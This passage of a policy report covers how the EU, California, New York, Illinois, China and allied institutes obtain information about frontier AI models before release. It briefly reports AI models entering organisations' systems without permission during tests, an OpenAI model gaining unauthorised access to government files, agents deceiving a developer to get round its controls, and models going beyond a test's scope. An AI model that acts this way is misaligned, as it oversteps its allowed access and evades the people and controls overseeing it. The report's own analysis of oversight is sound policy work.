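On paper, the Commission has a stronger right to test models than the voluntary agreements give CAISI or UK AISI. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when a company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Under the July regulation, its access can extend to the weights and everything the company's employees can reach, whereas UK AISI could not read GPT-5's full reasoning. The Commission may also have the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing.

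It is less clear how far this right covers an unreleased model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could cite that exclusion to resist a request. The Commission could reply that the notification duty and the interim measures would make little sense if the Act applied only from launch.

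*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies to breaches of the Act, misleading or incomplete answers, and refusals to give access. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company of Alphabet's size. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for failures over information and access, although Christoph gives one of 1%.

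If a developer offers during talks with the AI Office to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case without a fine. American officials had no comparable procedure in the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

### The first information requests

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the Commission receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which it still prefers to formal measures. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it used them within the month.

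Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier, since Borak had already reported them. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president in charge of technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data. She confirmed to the Polish broadcaster TVN24 that OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China were among the recipients.

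The safety questions covered protection against model theft, the use of outside evaluators and monitoring after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission also sent guidance on carrying out outside evaluations. Virkkunen said that some developers got no request because officials had already been in close contact with them.

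The EU's requests for information followed the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026). Officials asked how companies control their models in general. Such questions can improve later releases, but no public evidence links the requests to a delay or change in any particular launch.

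The Commission wants to test the most advanced models itself rather than depend on the companies' answers alone. It is building secure environments for this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays the German news site Heise. Staffing may limit how much it can do. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety, and they have to read the Model Reports as well as run any tests. The panel of 60 independent experts that supports them had only just held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

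### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers give the state information through a public report, confidential summaries about internal use, and incident reports.

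California requires a developer to post a transparency report on its website before making a new frontier model available to third parties, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains. On that wording, a limited preview for 30 companies would trigger the duty, but the European duty would not apply to a preview outside the EU. The report states the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also include their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe outside evaluators' role, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

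Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the information SB 53 requires can go in a system card. The law therefore made an existing practice mandatory for companies that already published a system card with every major model. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* points out that the law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risks. But state officials read the report when everyone else does, including anyone who might misuse the model.

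The confidential summaries are more unusual because they concern models that the company may never have released. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The words "any assessment" do not themselves require a developer to conduct one, which leaves a gap like the one in the 2023 federal order. California partly closes that gap by requiring a developer's published safety framework to cover risks from internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

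Summaries are three months apart, so the state could still have missed all of Claude Mythos Preview's internal use before its announcement. A summary might also omit a capability that matters a great deal to hospitals and banks, because it covers only risks from the company's own use of the model, such as the model escaping the company's control. A company could reasonably treat attacks by future customers as a separate subject.

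Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The definition mostly depends on physical or catastrophic harm. The theft of a model's weights counts if it leads to death or injury, so a company would have nothing to report under that heading if the theft had not yet hurt anyone. The European code would require a report within five days. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count in California only if officials decided that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, which is a separate category in the law.

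California's statute exempts incident reports and risk assessments from the state's public-records law, so companies can be more candid in them than in a system card. The office can't object to a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. A finding that the company had lied about a catastrophic risk would hurt it more by damaging its reputation.

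### The first year in California

Before SB 53 took effect, disclosure was poor. Rishi Bommasani, who belongs to a Stanford group that tracks AI transparency, told CalMatters (2025) that only three of the 13 companies the group had recently studied regularly reported incidents. Companies' average transparency scores had fallen over the previous year.

It is hard to say how much has changed, because the public cannot see the confidential filings and the state will not publish its first anonymised summaries of incidents until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment published in November, is the most detailed review so far. It calls the law a critical first step. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims.

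The system for checking what developers file is less developed than the filing requirements. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They still consider some basic questions open after a year, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a safety framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Some of the people involved have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answers, including one member of the writing group who now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another who works for Anthropic.

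Americans for Responsible Innovation made the criticism more bluntly a year earlier in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". The Carnegie recommendations suggest that the problem remained in November 2026.

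### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Her office announced at the signing that large developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. The reports will support a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

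New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and it could give New York's banks and hospitals early warning of an attack. It provides no warning of a capability that the developer has seen only in a test.

Illinois has passed SB 315, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups with the California and New York laws because all three rely on published safety frameworks. Its main addition is an annual independent compliance audit starting in 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, the kind of check that ARI found missing in California. But a model released the day after an audit could be on sale for a year before the next audit.

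### China's filing before launch

China is the clearest example of a country that requires companies to complete a filing before public release. Article 17 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots. The developer applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, which reviews the application. Although the process is officially a registration, it gives the regulator a power of approval because the company can't lawfully launch the service without completing it.

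This assessment has different aims from those described earlier in this report. A technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 listed 31 kinds of risk, most of which concern what a service might tell its users, such as content that undermines state power, discriminates or infringes someone's rights. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions, so a developer can't pass with a chatbot that avoids every awkward subject.

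A model could pass all of these tests and still be able to take over a company's network, because the tests measure answers to questions, not skill at long technical tasks. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally or for research. A company that ignores the rules faces a warning, an order to correct the problem or, in serious cases, suspension of the service, along with penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the procedure works at scale. China's example shows that a government can make developers wait for permission and still learn little about dangerous capabilities if it doesn't ask about them.

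### One model under every regime

The invented model described earlier took over the central server of a simulated network in 9 of 50 runs, partly by using an unknown flaw in a remote-access program. In this example, its developer is a large Californian company that has signed the European code. The company makes the discovery on 25 January 2027, gives a preview to 30 American organisations on 1 March, and releases the model to the public in the United States and the EU on 29 March. For comparison, it also opens a chatbot in China that day. It sends its quarterly summaries to California in early January and early April.

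| Authority | What the law has brought it by 29 March | Does it know of the capability on launch day? | What may come later |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A notice about computing power, sent during or before training; a Model Report or an interim version | Yes with the full report; perhaps only in outline with the interim one | Full test results by 19 April |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The public report of 1 March; a January summary that predates the discovery | In outline, from the public report | The April summary, if the company sees a risk from internal use |
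| New York | No filing about a test result | Only by reading the company's public report | An incident report within 72 hours of the company identifying an incident |
| Illinois | No audit yet | Only by reading the company's public report | Audits from 2028 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | A completed security assessment and filing | Probably not, because the tests mostly concern content | Further filings if the service changes |
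| US federal agencies and UK AISI | Nothing | Only if the company tells them or lets them test | Whatever the company volunteers |

None of the parties in the table has a legal right to hear about the 9 successful runs in January, when the company found them. The first required account appears on a public website on 1 March, and it would have to leave out the unpatched flaw in the remote-access program. The program's maker needs the information most but gets none of it from these filings.

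The federal agencies in the last row may know more than anyone else, because officials could have had the model itself from 30 January if the company used the voluntary American framework. Otherwise, they would have to rely on the same public report as Illinois.

### Warning or paperwork

Christoph worries that European enforcement could produce documents that satisfy a legal requirement without giving anyone safety information they can use. The table supports him on the question of advance warning. Even a good report can't help a hospital prepare for a product if both arrive at the same time, and a small office with several reports to read may take weeks to find the important page.

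Filing duties have some advantages over voluntary briefings. A company that misleads the Commission risks a large fine, so officials can compare its Model Report with what it said in a voluntary briefing and ask about any difference. The duties also bind companies that don't want to brief anyone. Meta did not sign the European code but still has to comply with the Act, and Chinese developers that would never volunteer for an American review have had to answer Virkkunen's questions. If several companies report their tests in a similar form for a few years, officials can see how quickly models' cyber skills are improving across the industry, which no single briefing would show.

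Defenders of SB 53 also argue that disclosure is less burdensome than the alternatives. The Reason Foundation praises the law for not requiring approval before release, which leaves developers free to experiment while the state learns which risks are real. This is a fair argument against requiring a licence, but a weaker one against requiring earlier notice, which need not delay a release.

The European code would need only a modest change to provide that notice. At present, a company that needs more time can first send its reasons for going ahead, then send the evaluation results up to 15 business days later. A cyber agency would benefit more if the company reported any serious new capability soon after its testers confirmed it and sent the justification later. An official who knows that a model succeeded in 9 of 50 runs can start looking for the vulnerable program's maker without knowing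 why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

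## Sharing findings with more than one government

The remote-access program in the invented example could run in a hospital in Osaka as easily as one in Ohio. Banks, power companies and ministries around the world use the operating systems and browsers in which Claude Mythos Preview found serious flaws, so a dangerous capability that an American company discovers soon matters to other countries. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported in December that AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The British target was the Department for Work and Pensions. Five days into the disruption, millions of people still could not use many of its online benefits services, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş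 saatte*.

Other governments can protect their own systems, and the European Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but only the developer's home government can easily delay a release everywhere. The US order of June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 away from users in countries whose governments had no say. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would also need US approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called the companies' participation voluntary. If CNBC was right, a foreign government that wants early access has to persuade the US government as well as the developer.

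### The request to test first

In September 2026, news broke that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, relaying a Politico report, cites a senior US official who said the government wanted to examine the models and secure American systems before partners received them. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The account is therefore fairly solid, although neither government has published the request.

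It is harder to tell whether the policy was new. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had also received Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute's early access would fit the official's description if US agencies had always received the models first, but nobody has published the order in which the two governments received them. Bloomberg treated the request as a change of policy.

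Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's request when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as soon as possible. It declined to discuss the request, and OpenAI declined to comment.

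British officials played down the effect. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's latest model, but wrote that it still received some of the world's most capable models before release. The government said it was working closely with the United States and both companies.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that UK AISI would keep its early access. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change, but he credited talks between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King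 Charles III. He was very confident that UK AISI could test the latest models, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Neither government has explained whether US agencies still test models first or how long the UK might have to wait for them.

By December, at least one company was giving UK AISI early access. UK AISI published tests in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over the institute's hardest simulated network, and OpenAI confirmed that the institute had used a pre-release version. The published results cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether Anthropic has resumed early access. UK AISI plans to test other companies' models later.

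After the tests, the National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the simulated network's security, told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It warned that assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date and advised organisations to disconnect from the internet any system that did not need it. Early testing had given officials a chance to prepare before the launch, but this public advice came about two weeks after the model had gone on sale.

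### Who got a briefing, and who got the model

After announcing Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic received many requests for access to the model or briefings about it. The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026) reports that by mid-May the company had agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely. Anthropic's responses to other authorities varied greatly.

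| Authority | Reported briefing or contact | Reported access to a Mythos model |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Worked directly with Anthropic | Mythos Preview before release, but not Mythos 5.1 in September |
| European Commission | High-level briefings, agreed by May | None |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Talks about access from spring | Mythos 5 by September, but not Mythos 5.1 |
| Japan's government and some banks | Talks with the US Treasury secretary | Early June |
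| CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team | Its ministry met Anthropic | Confirmed in November; one earlier report gave June |
| European Central Bank | None from Anthropic | None |
| US Federal Reserve | Helped to warn banks in April | None for at least three months |
| Canada and Australia | Anthropic agreed to brief a global body to which both belong | None |

The EU took five months to get access to Anthropic's most advanced cyber model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in May that officials had been trying to get it for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI offered the Commission's AI Office its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, along with security briefings. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members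 of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier responded that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

Anthropic offered ENISA the model at the end of May, but the two then had to agree on how to secure it on the European side, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The US export order arrived less than two weeks later. On 1 July the Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the offer. By then Anthropic had a newer version,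 which ENISA could not use.

ENISA got access to the model less than six weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, so the prospect of a formal demand may have helped. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" instead, and there is no public evidence that the Commission used its powers to get access.

Japan went through the US government and got an answer much sooner. During a visit ending on 13 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised that the Japanese government and financial institutions would have the model within two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI*. They got it about a week late, when Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June. Japan's finance minister thanked the company, but an American cabinet member had set the date for delivering its product. The episode is some of the clearest evidence of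 how much influence Washington had over the list of partners.

India also approached Washington, with less success. On 5 June, Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* reported that several Indian agencies already had the model. Four weeks later, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said the government was still discussing access with its "American counterparts" (Prokerala, *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model*, 2026). His statement is better evidence because he is a named official who was responsible for the talks. The June report may have mistaken an offer for working access, which would have been an easy mistake to make about ENISA too.

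On 13 July, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) still named American export restrictions as the main obstacle to India getting Mythos. The Commerce Department had withdrawn its order two weeks earlier, so the remaining obstacle was probably informal US consent. In November, an official told The Indian Express that CERT-In had only recently gained access to the model (*Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). India had been testing its systems with other models, which Krishnan thought could do 60% to 70% of the job. The rest may have included detecting the flaws that are hardest to find, which was why India wanted Mythos.

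Central banks had to gather information about Anthropic's Mythos model from whatever sources they could find. Investor.bg's *ЕЦБ проучва AI модела Mythos на Anthropic заедно с ръководителите на банките* reports that in April the European Central Bank arranged a call with the chief risk officers of eurozone banks to ask how dangerous they thought the model was. Some European bankers and officials hoped to learn more in informal conversations at that week's International Monetary Fund meetings. Even in Anthropic's home country, the US Federal Reserve helped call banks to an urgent meeting about the model but had no access to it for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

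Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, tried to get many of these authorities an answer at once by asking Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, which he chairs. Anthropic agreed. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries. These include Canada, Japan and Australia, but also China, which the White House had accused of copying American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic could hardly describe unpatched flaws to that audience, so the briefing would have had to stay general.

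Canada's bank regulator named Mythos in an April email warning the technology chiefs of Canadian banks, without waiting for a briefing. Stanciuc (2026) describes the email in *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, using records released under access-to-information rules. Japan's Financial Services Agency also urged institutions to prepare measures, including suspending their systems, before the Japanese government had the model. Officials could issue a general warning based on a public announcement, but they needed either the model or details of the flaws to find out which of their own programs were vulnerable.

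In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

### How findings can travel

The simplest route is for a developer to brief each government directly or give it access to the model. The developer knows most about its tests and can correct misunderstandings, but it has to negotiate with each recipient separately. ENISA and Anthropic argued for months over the type and scope of access, a dispute separate from the export order. Distrust can also limit how a government uses a model. CERT-In ran only small experiments because the model runs on servers outside the agency's control, and it did not want to expose sensitive government data there. The Indian Express also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA to help with offensive cyber operations.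 A foreign agency might reasonably hesitate to reveal weaknesses in its own networks to such a company.

National institutes can also pass findings to each other. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, according to AISI. In principle, a British tester could tell an American colleague which attack worked and how to repeat it. In May 2026 the UK signed a narrower agreement with Australia's institute. It covers good practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings, so Australian testers could learn how to measure a capability without getting access to the model.

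The main barrier to sharing findings between institutes is that they do not own the models. An institute that tests an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement will probably need the developer's consent to pass on confidential results, and a developer that fears leaks can refuse or share less next time. The home government can also intervene, as the White House did in September despite the 2024 agreement on sharing access.

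Intelligence agencies have secure channels that institutes lack. OpenAI briefed members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, on its cyber model in April, according to Axios. Canada and Australia may therefore have heard more about OpenAI's model than about Anthropic's. Classified channels suit details such as an unpatched flaw in military software, but the recipients may not be free to repeat what they learn. For example, an Australian officer who hears about a dangerous flaw still needs permission to tell the water company exposed to it. Japan and India are outside the alliance and would need separate arrangements.

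An international network of AI institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members including the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia. A group this large is useful for agreeing on how to test models, but it is a poor channel for an urgent finding about one unreleased model. The developer would have to trust every member to keep the finding secret, and export rules in the developer's country could bar some members from receiving technical details.

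For a specific software flaw, coordinated disclosure works better than any of these routes, because the software's maker can send the same patch to customers in every country without any government learning how capable the model is. Governments still need to talk to each other about the model's capability, because patches don't cover flaws the model hasn't found yet.

### The case for telling the home government first

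American officials want time to secure their own systems, and giving them that time can help other countries too. Many of the companies that write the world's most common software are American, so if a US review leads Microsoft or Apple to repair a flaw, British and Indian users get the repair as well. The developer's home government also has the most power to act on a bad result. If UK AISI found that an American model was too dangerous to release, it would have to persuade the developer or ask Washington for help.

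Security is another reason to start with one government. Every extra recipient adds people and computers through which a model could leak or escape. In the summer, UK AISI found that models had gone beyond the scope of one of its tests. Starting with one government also spares the developer conflicting instructions. The 2024 Seoul commitments already name home governments among the trusted actors who should receive sensitive details.

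These are good arguments for a short head start, but they do not justify keeping allies out until launch day, because the harm to allies depends mostly on how much time they have with the model before its public release. If US agencies had used the full 30 days and UK AISI could have started only when trusted partners got the model, it would have had 13 days with GPT-5.6 before the public launch. It would have had only a few days with GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI promised paying customers access almost immediately after the first partners.

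### The case against

Allies would depend on a US government that can change policy quickly. In the House of Lords debate, one speaker complained that the White House had gone from no AI regulation to total control when it gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) uses the same episode to argue that Europe needs rules for AI it does not build. A University of Surrey white paper warns that frontier AI is becoming important to both attackers and defenders of British networks. It calls direct competition with the United States and China all but impossible and discusses more realistic ways to preserve the UK's freedom of action.

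Better access rules could make this dependence less risky, though they would not remove it. For instance, a written promise of ten days with every covered model would let UK AISI plan its staffing and tests. The arrangement announced in October might already include such a promise, but Narayan's caution about its permanence suggests the UK cannot count on it.

Putting US agencies first also delays some of the best evidence. UK AISI is an experienced tester with much more money than its American counterpart, and it has published more about its findings, so American hospitals and banks benefit from its work too. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, because developers need their help to find problems such as jailbreaks. A rule that makes UK AISI wait for access delays that help.

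An ally may also suspect that Washington wants sole access to a model for other reasons. The NSA could use the head start to find flaws in foreign software and keep them for its own operations. No public evidence shows that this was the purpose of the September request. But the NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so other governments cannot easily verify that a delay is purely defensive.

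### Duplicated tests and crowded schedules

When several governments test a model, some repetition is useful, despite the objection that they will duplicate each other's work and make the developer's staff answer the same questions several times. For example, if American and British testers each see a model take over the same simulated network in 4 of 10 attempts, each result alone is compatible with a true success rate between 17% and 69%, by the Wilson formula used earlier. Combining the results gives 8 successes in 20 attempts, which narrows the range to between 22% and 61%.

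The gain is modest, and it depends on both teams using the same checkpoint, network and token budget. They could learn more by dividing the work. One team might test attacks on office networks while the other tests industrial equipment, with a few attempts repeated as a check. They would need to share their plans before starting, which is a good reason to revive the joint testing the two institutes promised in 2024.

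The worst outcome for developers would be for governments to insist on reviewing a model one after another. If five governments each wanted 30 days, the reviews would take 150 days. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so by the end of the reviews, leading models could complete tasks twice as long as the model under review could. Running the five reviews at the same time would take 30 days but put much more pressure on the developer's staff.

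Developers have said little publicly about how they would rank competing requests. Politico said the September request forced OpenAI and Anthropic to choose between withholding their models from one of the world's best-resourced testing bodies and risking displeasing the White House. Anthropic's statement on Mythos 5.1 suggests that its approach in practice is to widen access, but in coordination with the US government.

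OpenAI has treated foreign demand partly as an opportunity. It gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to major Japanese banks before Anthropic's model reached them, and offered it to European officials while Anthropic was still refusing. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, said the idea was to make sure Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure were "properly defended". That is a sensible aim, and the offer also introduces the company to potential customers. A government that accepts gets a model to test on its own systems, but it should not assume it will see the next one before release.

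A staggered review would address most of the concerns on both sides. US agencies could have exclusive access to a covered model for the first ten days of a 30-day window, and trusted allied institutes could join them for the remaining twenty. The US government would still learn of a serious danger first. The allies would get more time than UK AISI had with several of Anthropic's earlier models, and the developer would not have to postpone its launch. The plan would fail if the developer handed over the model only a week before release, which the voluntary framework allows, or if US officials decided during the first ten days that no one else should see it.

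## How shared information is protected and checked

A staggered review would give agencies in several countries access to an unreleased model, and each agency would have to keep it secret. A developer that doubts their ability to do so will share less. Officials worry about seeing too little, because they would then have to rely more on the developer's own account. Some of the protections that reassure developers also make that account harder to check.

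### What a developer has to lose

A briefing can reveal how a company trained a model, what it plans to build next and when it intends to launch. A nondisclosure agreement limits who may see this information, what they may use it for and how long they must keep it secret. In the US, the Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authorisation. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from people who request records. It covers only information that the company keeps private, so a chart the company has already shown to journalists is not covered. Agencies also cannot use the Act's exemptions to refuse a request from a congressional committee.

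Theft of the model would do far more damage than a leak of its launch date. The simplest defence is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let officials use the model remotely. But the developer can then record what the testers type, including questions that give away government secrets. Testing in a classified facility avoids this, but it puts the weights on computers the developer doesn't control.

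CAISI is looking for a way around this problem. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for secure computing between organisations. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes research into evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark stays confidential. OpenMined's main program, PySyft, lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing it or getting a copy, as ExecutiveGov explains. A test of an unreleased model along these lines might have four steps:

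1. The developer loads the model, and the agency loads its questions, into a locked computing environment that neither side can open alone.
2. Both sides approve the program that will run the test.
3. The program puts the questions to the model and scores the answers.
4. Only the results that both sides agreed to release leave the environment.

This would suit the NSA's classified benchmark, since it would keep the tasks from the developer and the weights from the NSA. It would work less well for a long simulated attack, where testers learn a lot by watching the model get stuck and giving it better tools, which they can't do if they receive only a score. The agreement is also for research, and the uses NIST mentions include measuring how AI affects workers' productivity, which is quite different from testing an unreleased model for dangerous cyber skills.

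Attack methods need different treatment because someone outside the government, often without a clearance, usually has to act on them. Intelligence agencies handle this by adding a "tear line" to some reports and writing a less sensitive version below it that the reader may pass on. In the invented briefing described earlier, the prompts that led the model through the network would stay above the line, while the warning about the flaw in the remote-access program would go below it, with enough detail to repair the flaw.

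The company also has to consider how the government itself might use a bad result. CAISI belongs to the department that ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. The government is also a customer, and Chambers' *White House Issues New Executive Order as AI Advances Continue* notes that Executive Order 14409 tries to give government customers priority access to new models. A purchasing officer who saw security review results could use them to bargain over the price or to choose a rival. A written limit on use can keep test results away from purchasing staff without weakening security much. A promise never to use them in enforcement would do much more harm to security, because officials might then have to ignore the worst findings.

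Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI did not stop the Pentagon from labelling the company a supply chain risk in March 2026. Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that this proved a vendor could still face sanctions if its ethics clashed with national security demands. He still thought the agreements gave business customers a form of "political insurance", because a company that sells to the government takes a risk by buying from an AI developer that is out of favour.

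Congress may also want to see the records. After the Democrats won both houses in November, the law firm WilmerHale predicted hearings, document requests and subpoenas in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). It advised AI companies to review their past dealings with the government and check how they retain documents. The prospect of a subpoena gives a company good reason to be accurate in a briefing, but may also lead it to put less in writing.

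### How an accurate briefing can still mislead

If the company in the invented example wanted to make its model look safer than it was without lying, it could choose among several true statements.

| Problem | What officials hear | What the company leaves out | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected tests | The model failed all 10 attempts to take over a simulated network | It succeeded on other networks | Get a list of every test, and rerun some of them |
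| Weak attempts to draw out the skill | The model failed when it had one hour | It sometimes succeeds when it has eight | Rerun the test with the officials' own tools and limits |
| Old checkpoint | The January version scored 18% | The company has a stronger version from March | Identify the exact version, and retest the new one |
| Omitted failures | The filters stopped all 50 open requests for an attack | A disguised request got through | Read the raw logs, and talk to staff |

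A company that runs several tests can easily pick a reassuring result to report, because chance produces some. Suppose the model's true success rate is 18% on each of five networks, and the company makes ten attempts on each. The chance of no successes on a given network is 0.82¹⁰, or 13.7%. The chance that at least one of the five shows no successes is 1 − 0.863⁵, or about 52%. In that case, the company could truthfully report "0 out of 10" even though the model was as dangerous as in the original briefing.

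Officials can guard against selective reporting by asking for the test plan before testing begins and for the result of every planned test afterwards. An outside auditor can then compare the reported tests with the company's computing records, where a long cyber test will show up because it uses a lot of processor time. To check whether the reported results are right, officials can rerun tests. They will rarely have time to rerun them all, so they could pick a few at random and add any that the release decision depends on.

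A weak test is harder to spot from a written report. Even if the company reports its time limit and tools, an official may not know that better tools would have changed the result. Testers can check whether the time limit was too short by repeating the task with several limits. If the score is still rising at the longest one, the test has not measured the most the model can do. Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with much the same access as its staff, could also see which approaches the company's testers tried and which they did not.

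However, evaluators depend on the company's permission. Amodei and Altman have both promoted independent evaluation firms, but the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them, the Associated Press reports. Embedded evaluators would be much more useful to officials if their contract let them report directly to the government and barred the company from ending the work because of a bad finding. They might still come to share the assumptions of the company staff they work with, so the company and the government would need to change the team from time to time.

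To check whether they tested an older checkpoint than the one released, officials can ask for a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. They record the hash of the version they test and compare it with the hash of the released version. If the two match, the weights are the same. A mismatch shows only that something changed, which could be a trivial adjustment or a month of further training, so officials would have to ask what the company did and repeat a few important tests. They also need someone to confirm that the hash came from the model that was running. Filters are separate software, so the company would have to identify their versions too.

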